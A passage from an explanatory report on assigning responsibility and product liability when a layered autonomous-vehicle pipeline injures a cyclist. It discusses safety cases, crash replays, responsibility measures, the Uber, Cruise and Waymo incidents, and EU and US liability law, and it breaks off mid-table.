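By signing claim 1, M's head of safety accepts the remaining risk for the stated use and agrees to answer for that judgement. The signature should also mean that they have read the evidence, which QinetiQ's signature did not. The Nimrod Review singled out eight people in the three organisations for significant criticism over the safety case, so a signatory cannot count on the organisation to take all the blame.

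The York researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly, whose advice Haddon-Cave endorses, prefer a safety case to argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and to state where more work is needed. Whoever signs a safety case does not promise that there will be no accidents. M's head of safety could sign for streets where the car stays behind bicycles and refuse to sign for overtaking until somebody has tested claim 6.

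The safety manager at R, a supplier, signs only for claim 4, which states that the rule layer approves no path that breaks a coded limit. By signing, the manager does not claim that the overtake is safe.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the company whose safety case is being assessed. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assess the technical content. The company receives no special certificate. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman says that only "the people in the room" know when the assessor has signed off, though he encourages companies to use an outside assessor.

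A signature also does not determine who pays. Ryan and colleagues expect courts to use safety cases after an accident to establish who had which duty and whether they fulfilled it. Careful work can help a company defend itself against a negligence claim, but it is not a defence to strict liability, so M could have an excellent safety case and still owe €900,000.

A safety case can also help the cyclist's lawyer. If M sold the car despite a table listing "Nobody" beside claim 6, that row would be very damaging evidence in court, and a cautious company lawyer might suggest leaving it out. But an expert could still find the gap by comparing R's specification with L's, and M would have lost its best chance to fix it before anyone was hurt.

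## After harm: tracing the choice back to a layer

An expert can compare R's specification with L's and show that nobody allowed for a swerve. But this doesn't prove that the omission caused the accident, because the car's estimate of the bicycle's position may also have been wrong, or R's code may have had a bug. To find the cause, investigators secure the logs, rebuild the option set, replay the scene with one layer changed at a time, and match the results to a failure type on the map.

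### Securing the logs

Investigators have to act quickly, because the car may overwrite its data and the companies may replace their software. M has the car's logs, but L may have the only copy of the version of the component that was running that day. If L has since retrained the component and deleted that version, nobody can run the software that made the choice.

| What M needs to have recorded | What investigators may be unable to establish without it |
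|---|---|
| All six paths the planner generated | Whether the planner offered a safe path |
| R's decision on each path, and the rule behind each rejection | Whether R's layer removed a safe path |
| L's score for each approved path | Whether overtaking won narrowly or easily |
| Positions, speeds and labels from the perception software | Whether a perception error misled both layers |
| The exact version and settings of every component | Whether a replay uses the same system |
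| The time of each step | Whether the car acted on outdated information |
| Messages to and from remote staff | Whether a person influenced the choice |

Some of these records can replace others. If investigators have the perception data and the exact software, and the software always gives the same output for the same input, they can regenerate the paths, R's decisions and L's scores. They cannot use the scores to recover the positions that produced them.

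Even a complete log won't show why L made its choice. Scores of 0.91 for overtaking and 0.62 for staying behind would show only that the choice wasn't close. Investigators can learn a little more by deleting the pothole from the scene and running L again. If the scores stay the same, the pothole made no difference to the choice.

Regulators can demand much of this material. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the US road safety agency NHTSA asked Waymo about cars that had passed stopped school buses. It requested the software version in each incident, video starting at least 30 seconds before a possible violation, and details of any involvement by remote staff. Waymo had to show the video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, and briefly explain each decision. An incomplete answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day.

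NHTSA asked Waymo for more views of the car's planning wherever the video did not explain the car's behaviour, which leaves Waymo to judge what counts as an explanation. It did not specifically ask for the paths that the software had considered and rejected.

### Replaying the accident

The first replay should keep the logged conditions unchanged. If the car does not overtake this time, either the log is incomplete or the software's choice involves chance. If it involves chance, many replays are needed to measure how often the car overtakes. Overtaking in 620 of 1,000 runs is regular behavior, while overtaking in two is a rare error.

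For the cyclist's accident, the replays might give these results:

| Replay | What investigators change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The car overtakes and hits the cyclist |
| B | The bicycle's logged position, corrected from video | The car overtakes and hits the cyclist |
| C | R's limit, from 1.5 to 2.5 metres | R's layer rejects the overtake, and there is no collision |
| D | L's pick, from overtaking to staying behind | There is no collision |
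| E | R's layer, swapped for another that meets M's specification | The car overtakes and hits the cyclist |
| F | L's component, swapped for another that meets M's specification | The car overtakes and hits the cyclist |

Replay B rules out an error in the bicycle's position. Replays C and D show that a different limit or a different pick would have prevented the accident. Replays E and F show that both suppliers delivered what M asked for. On the map, this is a failed assumption between two layers, so M answers first.

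Investigators who ran only replay C might blame R, while those who ran only replay D might blame L. Replay C could equally count as a change to M's instructions, since M asked R to enforce the legal minimum. Investigators can determine whose decision the limit was only from the specifications and contracts, so they need those documents as well as the logs.

Replays also have a weakness. In C and D the car is no longer beside the bicycle, but the recorded cyclist still moves as if it were. This hardly matters here, because the pothole explains the swerve. If the cyclist had wobbled because the car came so close, investigators would need a model of how cyclists react to cars, and two reasonable models could give different results.

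### Why both layers count as causes

Lawyers often begin with a "but-for" test, under which an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Replays C and D confirm that R's approval and L's choice both meet this test. The same will be true of most accidents in a pipeline like M's, because the car takes a path only if R's layer approves it and L's component picks it.

The test does not rank the two causes. Ryan and colleagues link such cases to the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of working out who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome.

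The but-for test can instead miss a cause when there is a backup. Suppose M wanted fewer needless stops, so it bought two checkers and let the car take any path that at least one of them approved. Both approve the overtake. If either had rejected it, the other would still have let it through. Neither checker passes the but-for test, even though the car could not have overtaken without approval from at least one of them.

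### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares

In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to grade causes like these. They define a party's degree of responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so $k$ is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

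In M's original car, the accident depends directly on the approval of the checker, R, and the choice of the chooser, L, so each scores 1. With two checkers, the chooser still scores 1, because a different choice would have prevented the accident. Each checker scores 1/2, because its approval would be decisive only if the other checker had rejected the option.

Shapley shares, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divide a total of 1 among the parties instead. The calculation adds the parties' acts one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one act completes the set needed for the harm. A party's share is the fraction of orders in which its act completes the set.

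One checker and one chooser can come in two orders, and whichever comes second completes the set, so each gets 1/2. Two checkers and a chooser can come in six orders. The chooser completes the set in the four orders where at least one checker comes before it, so it gets 2/3. In the other two, the chooser comes first and the next checker completes the set, so each checker gets 1/6.

| Arrangement | Party | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
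|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | Checker | 1 | 1/2 |
| One checker | Chooser | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two checkers, either approval enough | Each checker | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Two checkers, either approval enough | Chooser | 1 | 2/3 |

Shapley shares are a poor basis for dividing the €900,000, because the amount L owed would depend on how many checkers M had bought. L would owe €450,000 with one checker and €600,000 with two, even though L's component made the same choice both times.

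The degrees of responsibility cannot be used to divide a bill, since they add up to 2 in both arrangements. Shapley shares add up to 1, but they depend on who is included in the calculation. With one checker, adding M's decision to sell the car would give M, R and L 1/3 each. Adding the cyclist's swerve as well would reduce each share to 1/4.

Both calculations also leave out whether anyone was careless. R's and L's numbers would stay the same even if L had hidden a report about near misses, but a court might treat that report as the most important fact in the case. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame that depends on what a party believed beforehand. This is closer to a lawyer's question, but it still leaves out the parties' legal duties and contracts.

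The degrees are more useful to engineers. A degree of 1 means that changing that part alone would have prevented the accident. If a checker has a degree of 1/2, M can conclude that improving one checker would not have been enough.

### How far the car narrowed the cyclist's options

The measure that George and colleagues proposed in 2025 looks at the road users instead of the software. In simplified form it is

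$$\frac{V_{\text{expected}} - V_{\text{actual}}}{V_{\text{expected}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{actual}}$ is the size of the cyclist's set of collision-free movements, given what the car did, and $V_{\text{expected}}$ is the size that set would have had if the car had done what people would normally expect. Each movement is an acceleration of a certain strength and direction, held for a short time. A computer divides the possible accelerations into small groups, discards any group that could lead to a collision, and adds up the sizes of the rest.

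Under this formula, the overtake scores 0.3 because it leaves the cyclist 70 safe movements out of 100. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the car left the cyclist more room than expected. A second figure describes the cyclist's responsibility for their own path. It is 0.7, the 70 remaining movements divided by the 100 that would have been available if the car had behaved as expected.

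The result depends heavily on when investigators start measuring and what they expect the car to do. If they expect it to keep its speed and direction, and start measuring when it is already alongside the cyclist, a car that holds its course scores 0, even though the cyclist has lost 30 possible movements since the overtake began. To capture the decision to overtake, investigators have to start earlier and treat staying behind the cyclist as the expected action.

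This measure scores the car as a whole, but investigators could adapt it to score each approved path. Suppose the four paths would leave the cyclist with 100, 90, 85 and 70 possible movements. In that case, R's layer approved the path that left 70, which scores 0.3, and L's component chose it over three that left more room. The scores would help show what each layer contributed, but they would not determine how to divide €900,000 between R and L.

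### Uber, Tempe, 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, published a detailed timeline of the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. For the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the car's data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what its sensors had recorded. The car's software labelled Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle, as follows:

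| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

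Engineers usually use learned software to label objects. In Uber's car, fixed rules then determined how the system used each label. The system predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, treated an unknown object as stationary, and ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed.

A steadier label might not have saved Herzberg. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the system to predict her movement, but the system predicted that she would travel along the next lane instead of crossing into the car's lane. Keeping her earlier positions when the label changed would have addressed the problem more directly, and Uber made a change of this kind after the crash.

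Another rule delayed braking in an emergency. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It then braked, up to its limit of 7 m/s², only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually.

The system detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, according to the NTSB's final report, so the rule's delay used up nearly all the remaining time. The car was then travelling at about 19 m/s and had about 22 metres to go. By a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes need to reach full force, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to below 20 mph.

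Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and the automatic braking that Uber had deactivated. The NTSB found that Uber removed a layer of protection by not fully replacing these systems. Uber later made both available during automated driving.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It traces Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which the York team also identified, to an inadequate safety culture. It also cites the fact that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired. TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* reports that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem".

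The NTSB does not assign fault or blame when it determines probable cause, and US law bars its accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. This can encourage companies to cooperate, but an injured person's lawyer has to prove the case with other evidence. The operator was the only defendant in the criminal case.

The NTSB's findings do not establish how much each part of the software contributed. In particular, they do not show whether the car would have stopped in time if Uber had changed only the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. A replay with that one change could have tested this.

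### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car struck a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi's software then misclassified the accident as a side collision, and the vehicle began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. The robotaxi dragged her 20 feet, and she suffered severe injuries.

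Pulling over after a minor side collision can be sensible because it clears the road, but the Cruise robotaxi was acting on wrong information. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that the engineering firm Exponent identified. The robotaxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. These errors led it to continue driving instead of making an emergency stop.

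Replays would probably show that both the perception software and the post-collision rule contributed to the harm. The car would have stayed where it was if it had had the right information, or if the rule had forbidden it to move after hitting something until it had located every person it had just detected. Changing the rule is more useful for M's engineers, because no perception software is always right.

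Cruise had to answer mainly for what it told the authorities. Early on, it told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not mention the dragging. The company's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the official review. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later acknowledged that one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting.

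Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). By January 2024, the agencies investigating included the US Justice Department and the financial regulator, and Cruise had offered to settle with California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxis.

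The reviews leave questions open. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and Exponent to find the technical cause. The firm did not interview regulators, and its mandate did not cover whether Cruise's cars and operations were safe. Exponent's published analysis is redacted. The list of three errors also does not show whether the errors had a common source or which of the components involved had learned from data.

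Much less is known about GM, Cruise's parent company. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both companies. Its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover GM's, and it contains almost nothing about contact between the two companies. In the cyclist's case, similar reviewers might examine L's emails in detail and never ask what M knew.

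### Waymo's school bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and wait until the bus withdraws the signal. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped correctly but drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form manufacturers fill in when they recall a product.

A feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. It had caused no known trouble of this kind until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

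Waymo's account implies that neither part would have caused this behaviour alone. The feature had worked with the old predictions, and without the feature, the new predictions would not have made a waiting car move. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, each part has a degree of responsibility of 1.

Waymo's remedy changed the cars' priorities so that waiting for a school bus took precedence over getting out of the way. The company could instead have gone back to the old prediction method. So investigators should not assume that the part a company repairs was the part at fault. The company may have chosen that part because it was the quickest to change, or because reverting a newer part would lose its other benefits.

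According to Waymo's timeline, the first known incident happened on 22 September. Its engineers identified the problem in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. In December, after every car had been updated, it decided to conduct a formal recall.

The remedy did not end the incidents. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question of whether this was a school bus with active signals. A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

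The worker's wrong answer was an immediate cause of the violation, and the worker could easily become a liability sink. But Waymo also designed the system so that one wrong answer was enough to let the car proceed. A rule that kept the car waiting while its cameras showed an extended stop arm might have prevented the violation, depending on what the car's perception software had detected. The preliminary account does not include that information.

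The NTSB has since added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370, a radio station in Austin. The agency has not announced a probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query investigates whether the remedy was adequate and is not a finding against the company. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number is not public and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

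So far, only Waymo has answered to the regulator, which is simple because it developed the driving system and owns all the affected cars. The same recall could start a serious dispute between M, R and L, with the supplier of the feature blaming the new predictions and the supplier of the predictions blaming the feature. Waymo's form would not help them much, because it describes the faulty behaviour but leaves the cause field blank and does not identify which parts were learned.

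The later incidents may also have a different cause from the earlier ones. In January, the car moved off after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, not after it wrongly concluded that it was in a bus's way. If most of the later incidents resemble that one, the update may have fixed the original fault, and Waymo will need to change how its cars use remote advice. If the cars are still moving off to clear the way for buses, the update was inadequate. NHTSA could distinguish the two causes by replaying each incident with the remote worker's answer changed to "Yes".

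## Applying the European Union's product liability directive

A replay can show that R and L delivered what M asked for, but the cyclist still needs a legal claim to recover the €900,000. European Union law provides one that doesn't require anyone to have been careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The cyclist has to prove that a product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. Suppose M sold the car in Germany in January 2027, so that the new rules cover it.

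### Software as a product

Article 4 of the directive ends a dispute among lawyers by including software in the definition of a product, whether the car stores it or reaches it over a network. R's layer and L's component are therefore products as well as parts of the car, and R and L are manufacturers. As heise's *Update for liability law* explains, it will no longer matter whether a physical part or a faulty line of code caused the damage.

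The directive does not cover every contributor. If R's layer included free open-source code that volunteers had written outside any business, R and M could be liable for that code, but the volunteers could not. Information is not a product under the directive, so a company that sold L video recordings of cyclists for training would probably not be liable, even if none of the recordings showed a cyclist swerving. L would be responsible for what its component learned from them.

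Only people, not companies, can claim for their losses, although an insurer that has paid the cyclist may be able to take over the cyclist's claim. Suppose the €900,000 consists of €600,000 for care and lost earnings, €297,000 for pain and suffering, and €3,000 for the bicycle. The directive covers pain and suffering only as far as national law does. Germany's draft law allowed such claims, according to an overview by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026). A courier who used the bicycle only for work could not claim the €3,000 but could still claim the rest. The car's owner cannot claim for the dented car under the directive.

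National law cannot cap the total. Even if R's contract with M says that R is never liable for accidents, that clause does not affect the cyclist's claim.

### When the car is defective

Under Article 7, a car is defective if it lacks either the safety that people may expect or the safety that EU or national law requires. M therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that the car left the legal 1.5 metres, because the public may expect more than the legal minimum. People can reasonably expect a self-driving car to allow for a cyclist's swerve round a pothole. A warning in the owner's manual would not make the car safe enough, and the cyclist would not have read it.

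If the EU makes UN Regulation 185 compulsory, its standard of a competent and careful driver will become part of the safety that the law requires.

The directive gives M some protection. A court may not call the car defective solely because a better one exists, so it cannot find a defect just because a competitor's car leaves 2.5 metres, or just because M raised its own limit to 2.5 metres after the accident. A recall is relevant evidence but does not by itself create a presumption that the car was defective.

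The cyclist can win against M without identifying which layer was defective. The court can compare the overtake with what the public is entitled to expect of the car, however M divided the decision between its suppliers. The distinction between the layers matters when the cyclist also sues R or L.

### Safeguards and unexpected behaviour

Article 7 requires the court to take into account any failure by a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" to fulfil that purpose. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smoke alarm. If R's layer counts as such a product, the cyclist has a much easier case against R, because the layer allowed a manoeuvre that hurt somebody.

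The wording does not exclude software or components, so the answer depends mainly on what R's layer was for. If R sold it as protection against collisions, its purpose was to prevent damage. If R sold it as a module that enforces the numerical limits in the traffic code, its purpose was legal compliance, which it achieved. Courts also consider how a manufacturer presents its product, so R's sales brochure could count against R.

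Even for a collision shield, failure to prevent a collision is only one of several circumstances a court would weigh. R could also argue that the shield did not fail because R designed it only for cyclists who ride straight on, just as a smoke alarm does not fail when it misses a fire in the house next door. That argument is weak if R never told M about the limit. A checker placed after L's component would be closer to a smoke alarm than R's layer is, since its only job would be to stop dangerous choices. No court has applied the new factor yet, because it covers only products that go on sale from 9 December 2026.

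Courts judging a product must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. R could foresee that M would connect the rule layer to a component that picks from the approved list. If such components usually treat every approved path as safe, R should at least have explained what the layer's approval meant. L could also foresee that a rule layer might check only for legality.

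L might say that nobody could have predicted its component's choice. Under recital 32, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The recital is about products that continue to learn after sale, and L could reply that its component changes only when L sends an update. This would not help L much, because the test for a defect is how safe the product was. L's failure to predict the choice is therefore not an excuse in itself.

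### Who is liable

M is liable under Article 8 as the manufacturer of a defective car. Its liability includes damage from a defective component if M built the component into the car or allowed somebody else to do so. M therefore cannot escape liability by proving that R's code was wrong. M is also liable if L sends the cars an update with M's consent and they start to overtake more often.

To hold a supplier liable, the cyclist also has to prove that the supplier's component was defective and made the car defective. This is difficult in the example because both components did what their suppliers had promised. The car can be defective even if neither component is, because the combination lacked the necessary safety. In that case only M is liable.

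If M and a supplier are both liable, the cyclist can claim the full €900,000 from either. If L were based in California, the cyclist could also claim from the company that imported L's component into the EU, or from its authorised representative there.

### Evidence and presumptions

Under Article 9, the cyclist can ask the court for access to the companies' logs. Once the cyclist has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. A video of the overtake and a medical report would probably make the claim plausible. The court can require M to present its data in a form that people without technical training can follow. It can also protect trade secrets, for example by letting only a few people see L's training records.

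This duty applies to defendants. If the cyclist sues only M, the order covers only the evidence M holds, and M may never have seen L's training records or test reports. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The cyclist therefore has a reason to sue all three companies, even if only M is likely to pay. But in countries where the loser pays the winner's legal costs, suing R and L unsuccessfully could be expensive.

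The court can also order M to compile evidence it already has, such as a list of every path that R's layer approved in the ten seconds before the accident. A replay with a different limit would be a new experiment, so the cyclist might have to pay an expert to run it. National rules on compiling evidence may differ. Covington reports that Denmark's draft law expressly allowed courts to order newly compiled documents, while Finland's only let them decide how a company presents existing evidence.

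Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, warns that many EU countries do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure. If M's in-house lawyer had emailed the safety team to suggest deleting the row marked "Nobody" from the safety case, the cyclist might be able to obtain that email.

Article 10 then makes proof easier. A court must presume that the car was defective in any of these situations, unless M proves otherwise:

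- M does not disclose the relevant evidence that it has to disclose.
- The car breaks a mandatory product safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage, such as the car mounting the pavement for no reason.

According to recital 46, breaking a safety rule includes selling a product without the logging equipment that the law requires. Once the UN rules are compulsory, this would include selling a car without the data storage system they describe. But the UN rules do not appear to require a record of the paths that R's layer approved, so lacking one would probably not create a presumption. If M never made that record, it also cannot disclose it.

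The cyclist could then rely on another presumption, which applies if it would be excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the damage. The cyclist would only have to show that the defect or link is likely. The European Parliament and Council name machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and the cyclist does not have to explain how L's component works. National courts often require a high degree of probability, so evidence that made a defect 60% likely might fail under the ordinary standard but succeed here, although the directive gives no percentage for "likely".

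Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may set a lower threshold for "excessive difficulties". Courts may have to decide whether this is allowed, because the directive does not expressly let countries vary the threshold.

The cyclist should have little trouble showing that the defect caused the damage. Once the cyclist has established a defect, the court presumes this link if the damage is typical of that defect, and hitting a cyclist is typical of a car that passes cyclists too closely.

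### Each company's best defence

M has several defences under Article 11, but most of them fail:

- M could argue that the defect appeared only after the sale. This does not help if the defect is in software or updates that M controls.
- M could argue that the law caused the defect, because the 1.5 metres come from the traffic code. But the code sets a minimum and does not tell the car to overtake, so the car could have obeyed it by waiting.
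- M could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Britain's Highway Code warns drivers about exactly this kind of swerve.

M's best defence is therefore that the car was not defective, perhaps because the pothole was so hard to see that a careful driver would have overtaken too. M could also argue that the cyclist was partly to blame, which could reduce the compensation M owes, although the town's failure to repair the pothole could not.

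R and L have a better defence, available only to component manufacturers. A supplier is not liable if it proves that the car's defect came from the car's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. R and L would each produce M's request, and both should succeed if the requests were in writing and the components followed them. A supplier that relies on a phone call it never wrote down may be unable to prove its defence.

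The defence has no exception for a supplier that knew the instructions were dangerous. If L's tests had shown near misses with swerving cyclists and L had not told M, L might still escape liability under the directive. The cyclist could instead sue L for negligence under national law, since the directive still allows such claims.

Standard products are harder to judge. Suppose M bought R's layer from a catalogue, with the limit already set to 1.5 metres. R could not blame M's instructions, because M gave none. R would have to prove that the defect came from M's design, which connected a legality filter to a component that treated every option on the filter's list as safe.

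This is how the claim would probably end if the facts were different:

| What went wrong | M | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| M asked neither supplier to allow for a swerve | Liable | Not liable, because of M's instructions | Not liable, because of M's instructions |
| A bug made R's layer approve a gap of 1.3 metres | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| M asked L to leave room for a swerve, but L's component did not | Liable | Not liable | Liable |
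| M combined two standard products | Liable | Depends on whether M's design caused the defect | Depends on whether M's design caused the defect |
| An odd pattern of shadows led L's component to overtake | Liable, unless nobody could have discovered the flaw | Not liable | Liable, unless nobody could have discovered the flaw |

The defence for undiscoverable defects is most likely to succeed in the example with the shadows. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge anyone could have accessed, not on what L knew or how much testing L could afford. Engineers know that learned vision systems sometimes misread unusual scenes, but L would argue that this general knowledge did not enable anyone to find this particular failure. The directive does not settle how specific the knowledge has to be.

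### Whether the law is stricter on written rules

The choice between written rules and training may itself affect who is liable. In *All Agents Created Equal?*, Lerch argues that courts may in effect judge rule-based software more strictly than learned software. The argument starts from a test that German and American courts use for faulty designs, which weighs the cost of a safety measure against the danger it would remove. Lerch wrote about the 1985 rules and an early proposal for the new ones.

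Written code can be correct, meaning that it does exactly what its specification requires. Engineers can usually fix a known bug cheaply, and in a car the danger is great, so weighing the cost of the fix against the danger nearly always goes against the manufacturer. Lerch doubts that the cost of finding the bug counts, because a separate and much stricter defence covers undiscoverable defects. Engineers cannot prove that a learned component is correct. They can only test it, and since no court can demand perfect testing, the amount of testing required becomes a question of reasonable cost.

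Suppose R's and L's software each contain a hidden flaw that will cause one €900,000 accident. Finding either flaw would cost €2 million, and fixing it would then cost €5,000. The court would find R's software defective because the repair costs less than the accident, but for L it might add the €2 million of testing to the cost of the repair and find no defect.

Lerch worries that manufacturers could exploit this difference by replacing written rules with learned approximations. Lerch also discusses the American scholar Geistfeld, who would keep the strict examination of code for the rules that constrain or guide the learned part of a hybrid pipeline. R would then face the stricter standard, although its layer is easier to understand.

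The final directive weakens this argument. It aims to give injured people the same protection whatever technology is involved, and under recital 32 people can legitimately expect algorithms that prevent hazardous behaviour. L would struggle to convince a court that the public should expect a few dangerous overtakes because training is approximate. The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult also helps the cyclist more against L than against R. R's layer is easy to test, so the cyclist would probably have to prove a defect in it to the ordinary standard.

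But the directive does not specify how courts should weigh the cost of safety measures, and it keeps the separate defence for undiscoverable defects. German courts could therefore continue to take the cost of testing into account for L but not for R. This could determine which supplier is liable alongside M, but it would make little difference to the claim against M, because the court would judge what the whole car did.

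Lerch also recognises that correct software can be unsafe if its specification is flawed. R's layer is an example. If R escapes liability, it is because M wrote the specification, not because R's code was correct.

The guarantees in M's map may also have legal force. When a product departs from its manufacturer's own plans, courts can find a manufacturing defect without weighing costs. The German scholar Wagner does not think ordinary bugs qualify, because they affect every copy of the software. Lerch replies that a component's published specification works like a blueprint, so code that departs from it could have a manufacturing defect. R's approval of a 1.3-metre gap would then be a defect simply because R was guaranteed to reject it. Lerch leaves this question open.

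Lerch argues that manufacturers should explicitly code behaviour that the law requires, rather than rely on training to produce it. German law, for example, requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself in a state of minimal risk when it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The new directive does not dictate the technology, but a product that lacks legally required safety is defective on that ground alone. If a learned component stopped correctly 999 times out of 1,000, M would find it hard to defend the one failure.

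### The position on 9 December 2026

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text set the cut-off one day later, but Reed Smith reports that the EU has since corrected it. If M sold a car on 1 December 2026, the 1985 rules apply to it even if the accident happens in 2030. However, the directive treats a substantially modified product as newly put into service at the time of the change, so an update that let an older car drive itself might bring it under the new rules.

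The cyclist has three years to sue from the date they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company that is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the car went on the market.

The directive does not apply directly, so the cyclist's rights depend on whether the country has passed its own law. Reed Smith described progress in the 27 member states in August 2026, less than four months before the deadline:

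| Stage in August 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since adopted the new law, which its parliament passed in October and which applies from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria has published a draft, but its government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Northern Ireland, though outside the EU, also has to adopt the rules by the same deadline (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

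In a country that misses the deadline, the cyclist would have to sue under the existing national law. Courts there must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot apply the directive itself against M.

Countries also differ on the defence for undiscoverable defects, because the directive lets them keep existing exceptions to it. Finland does not offer the defence at all. Covington lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden as keeping it, some with exceptions for particular products. Germany excludes genetic engineering products from the defence, but not cars. If shadows led L's component to overtake, M and L could try this defence in Germany but not in Finland.

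A country can also abolish the defence for a specific category of products if it notifies the European Commission and shows that the change is proportionate and in the public interest. Automated vehicles could be such a category.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, such as a claim that L negligently kept its test results from M. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the cyclist would have to bring that claim under ordinary national rules of proof.

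## Applying United States product liability law

The United States has no counterpart to the EU directive. Product liability there is mostly state law, much of it made by judges, so the cyclist's rights depend on where the accident happens. Suppose M sells the same car in Florida, and the same accident there causes $900,000 in damage. Florida requires drivers to leave cyclists at least three feet (about 0.9 metres), so the overtake is again legal.

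The cyclist can combine several claims, and each depends on different facts about the pipeline:

| Claim | What the cyclist has to show | Facts needed about the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect, consumer-expectations test | The car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use | What the car did, and what M's advertising led people to expect |
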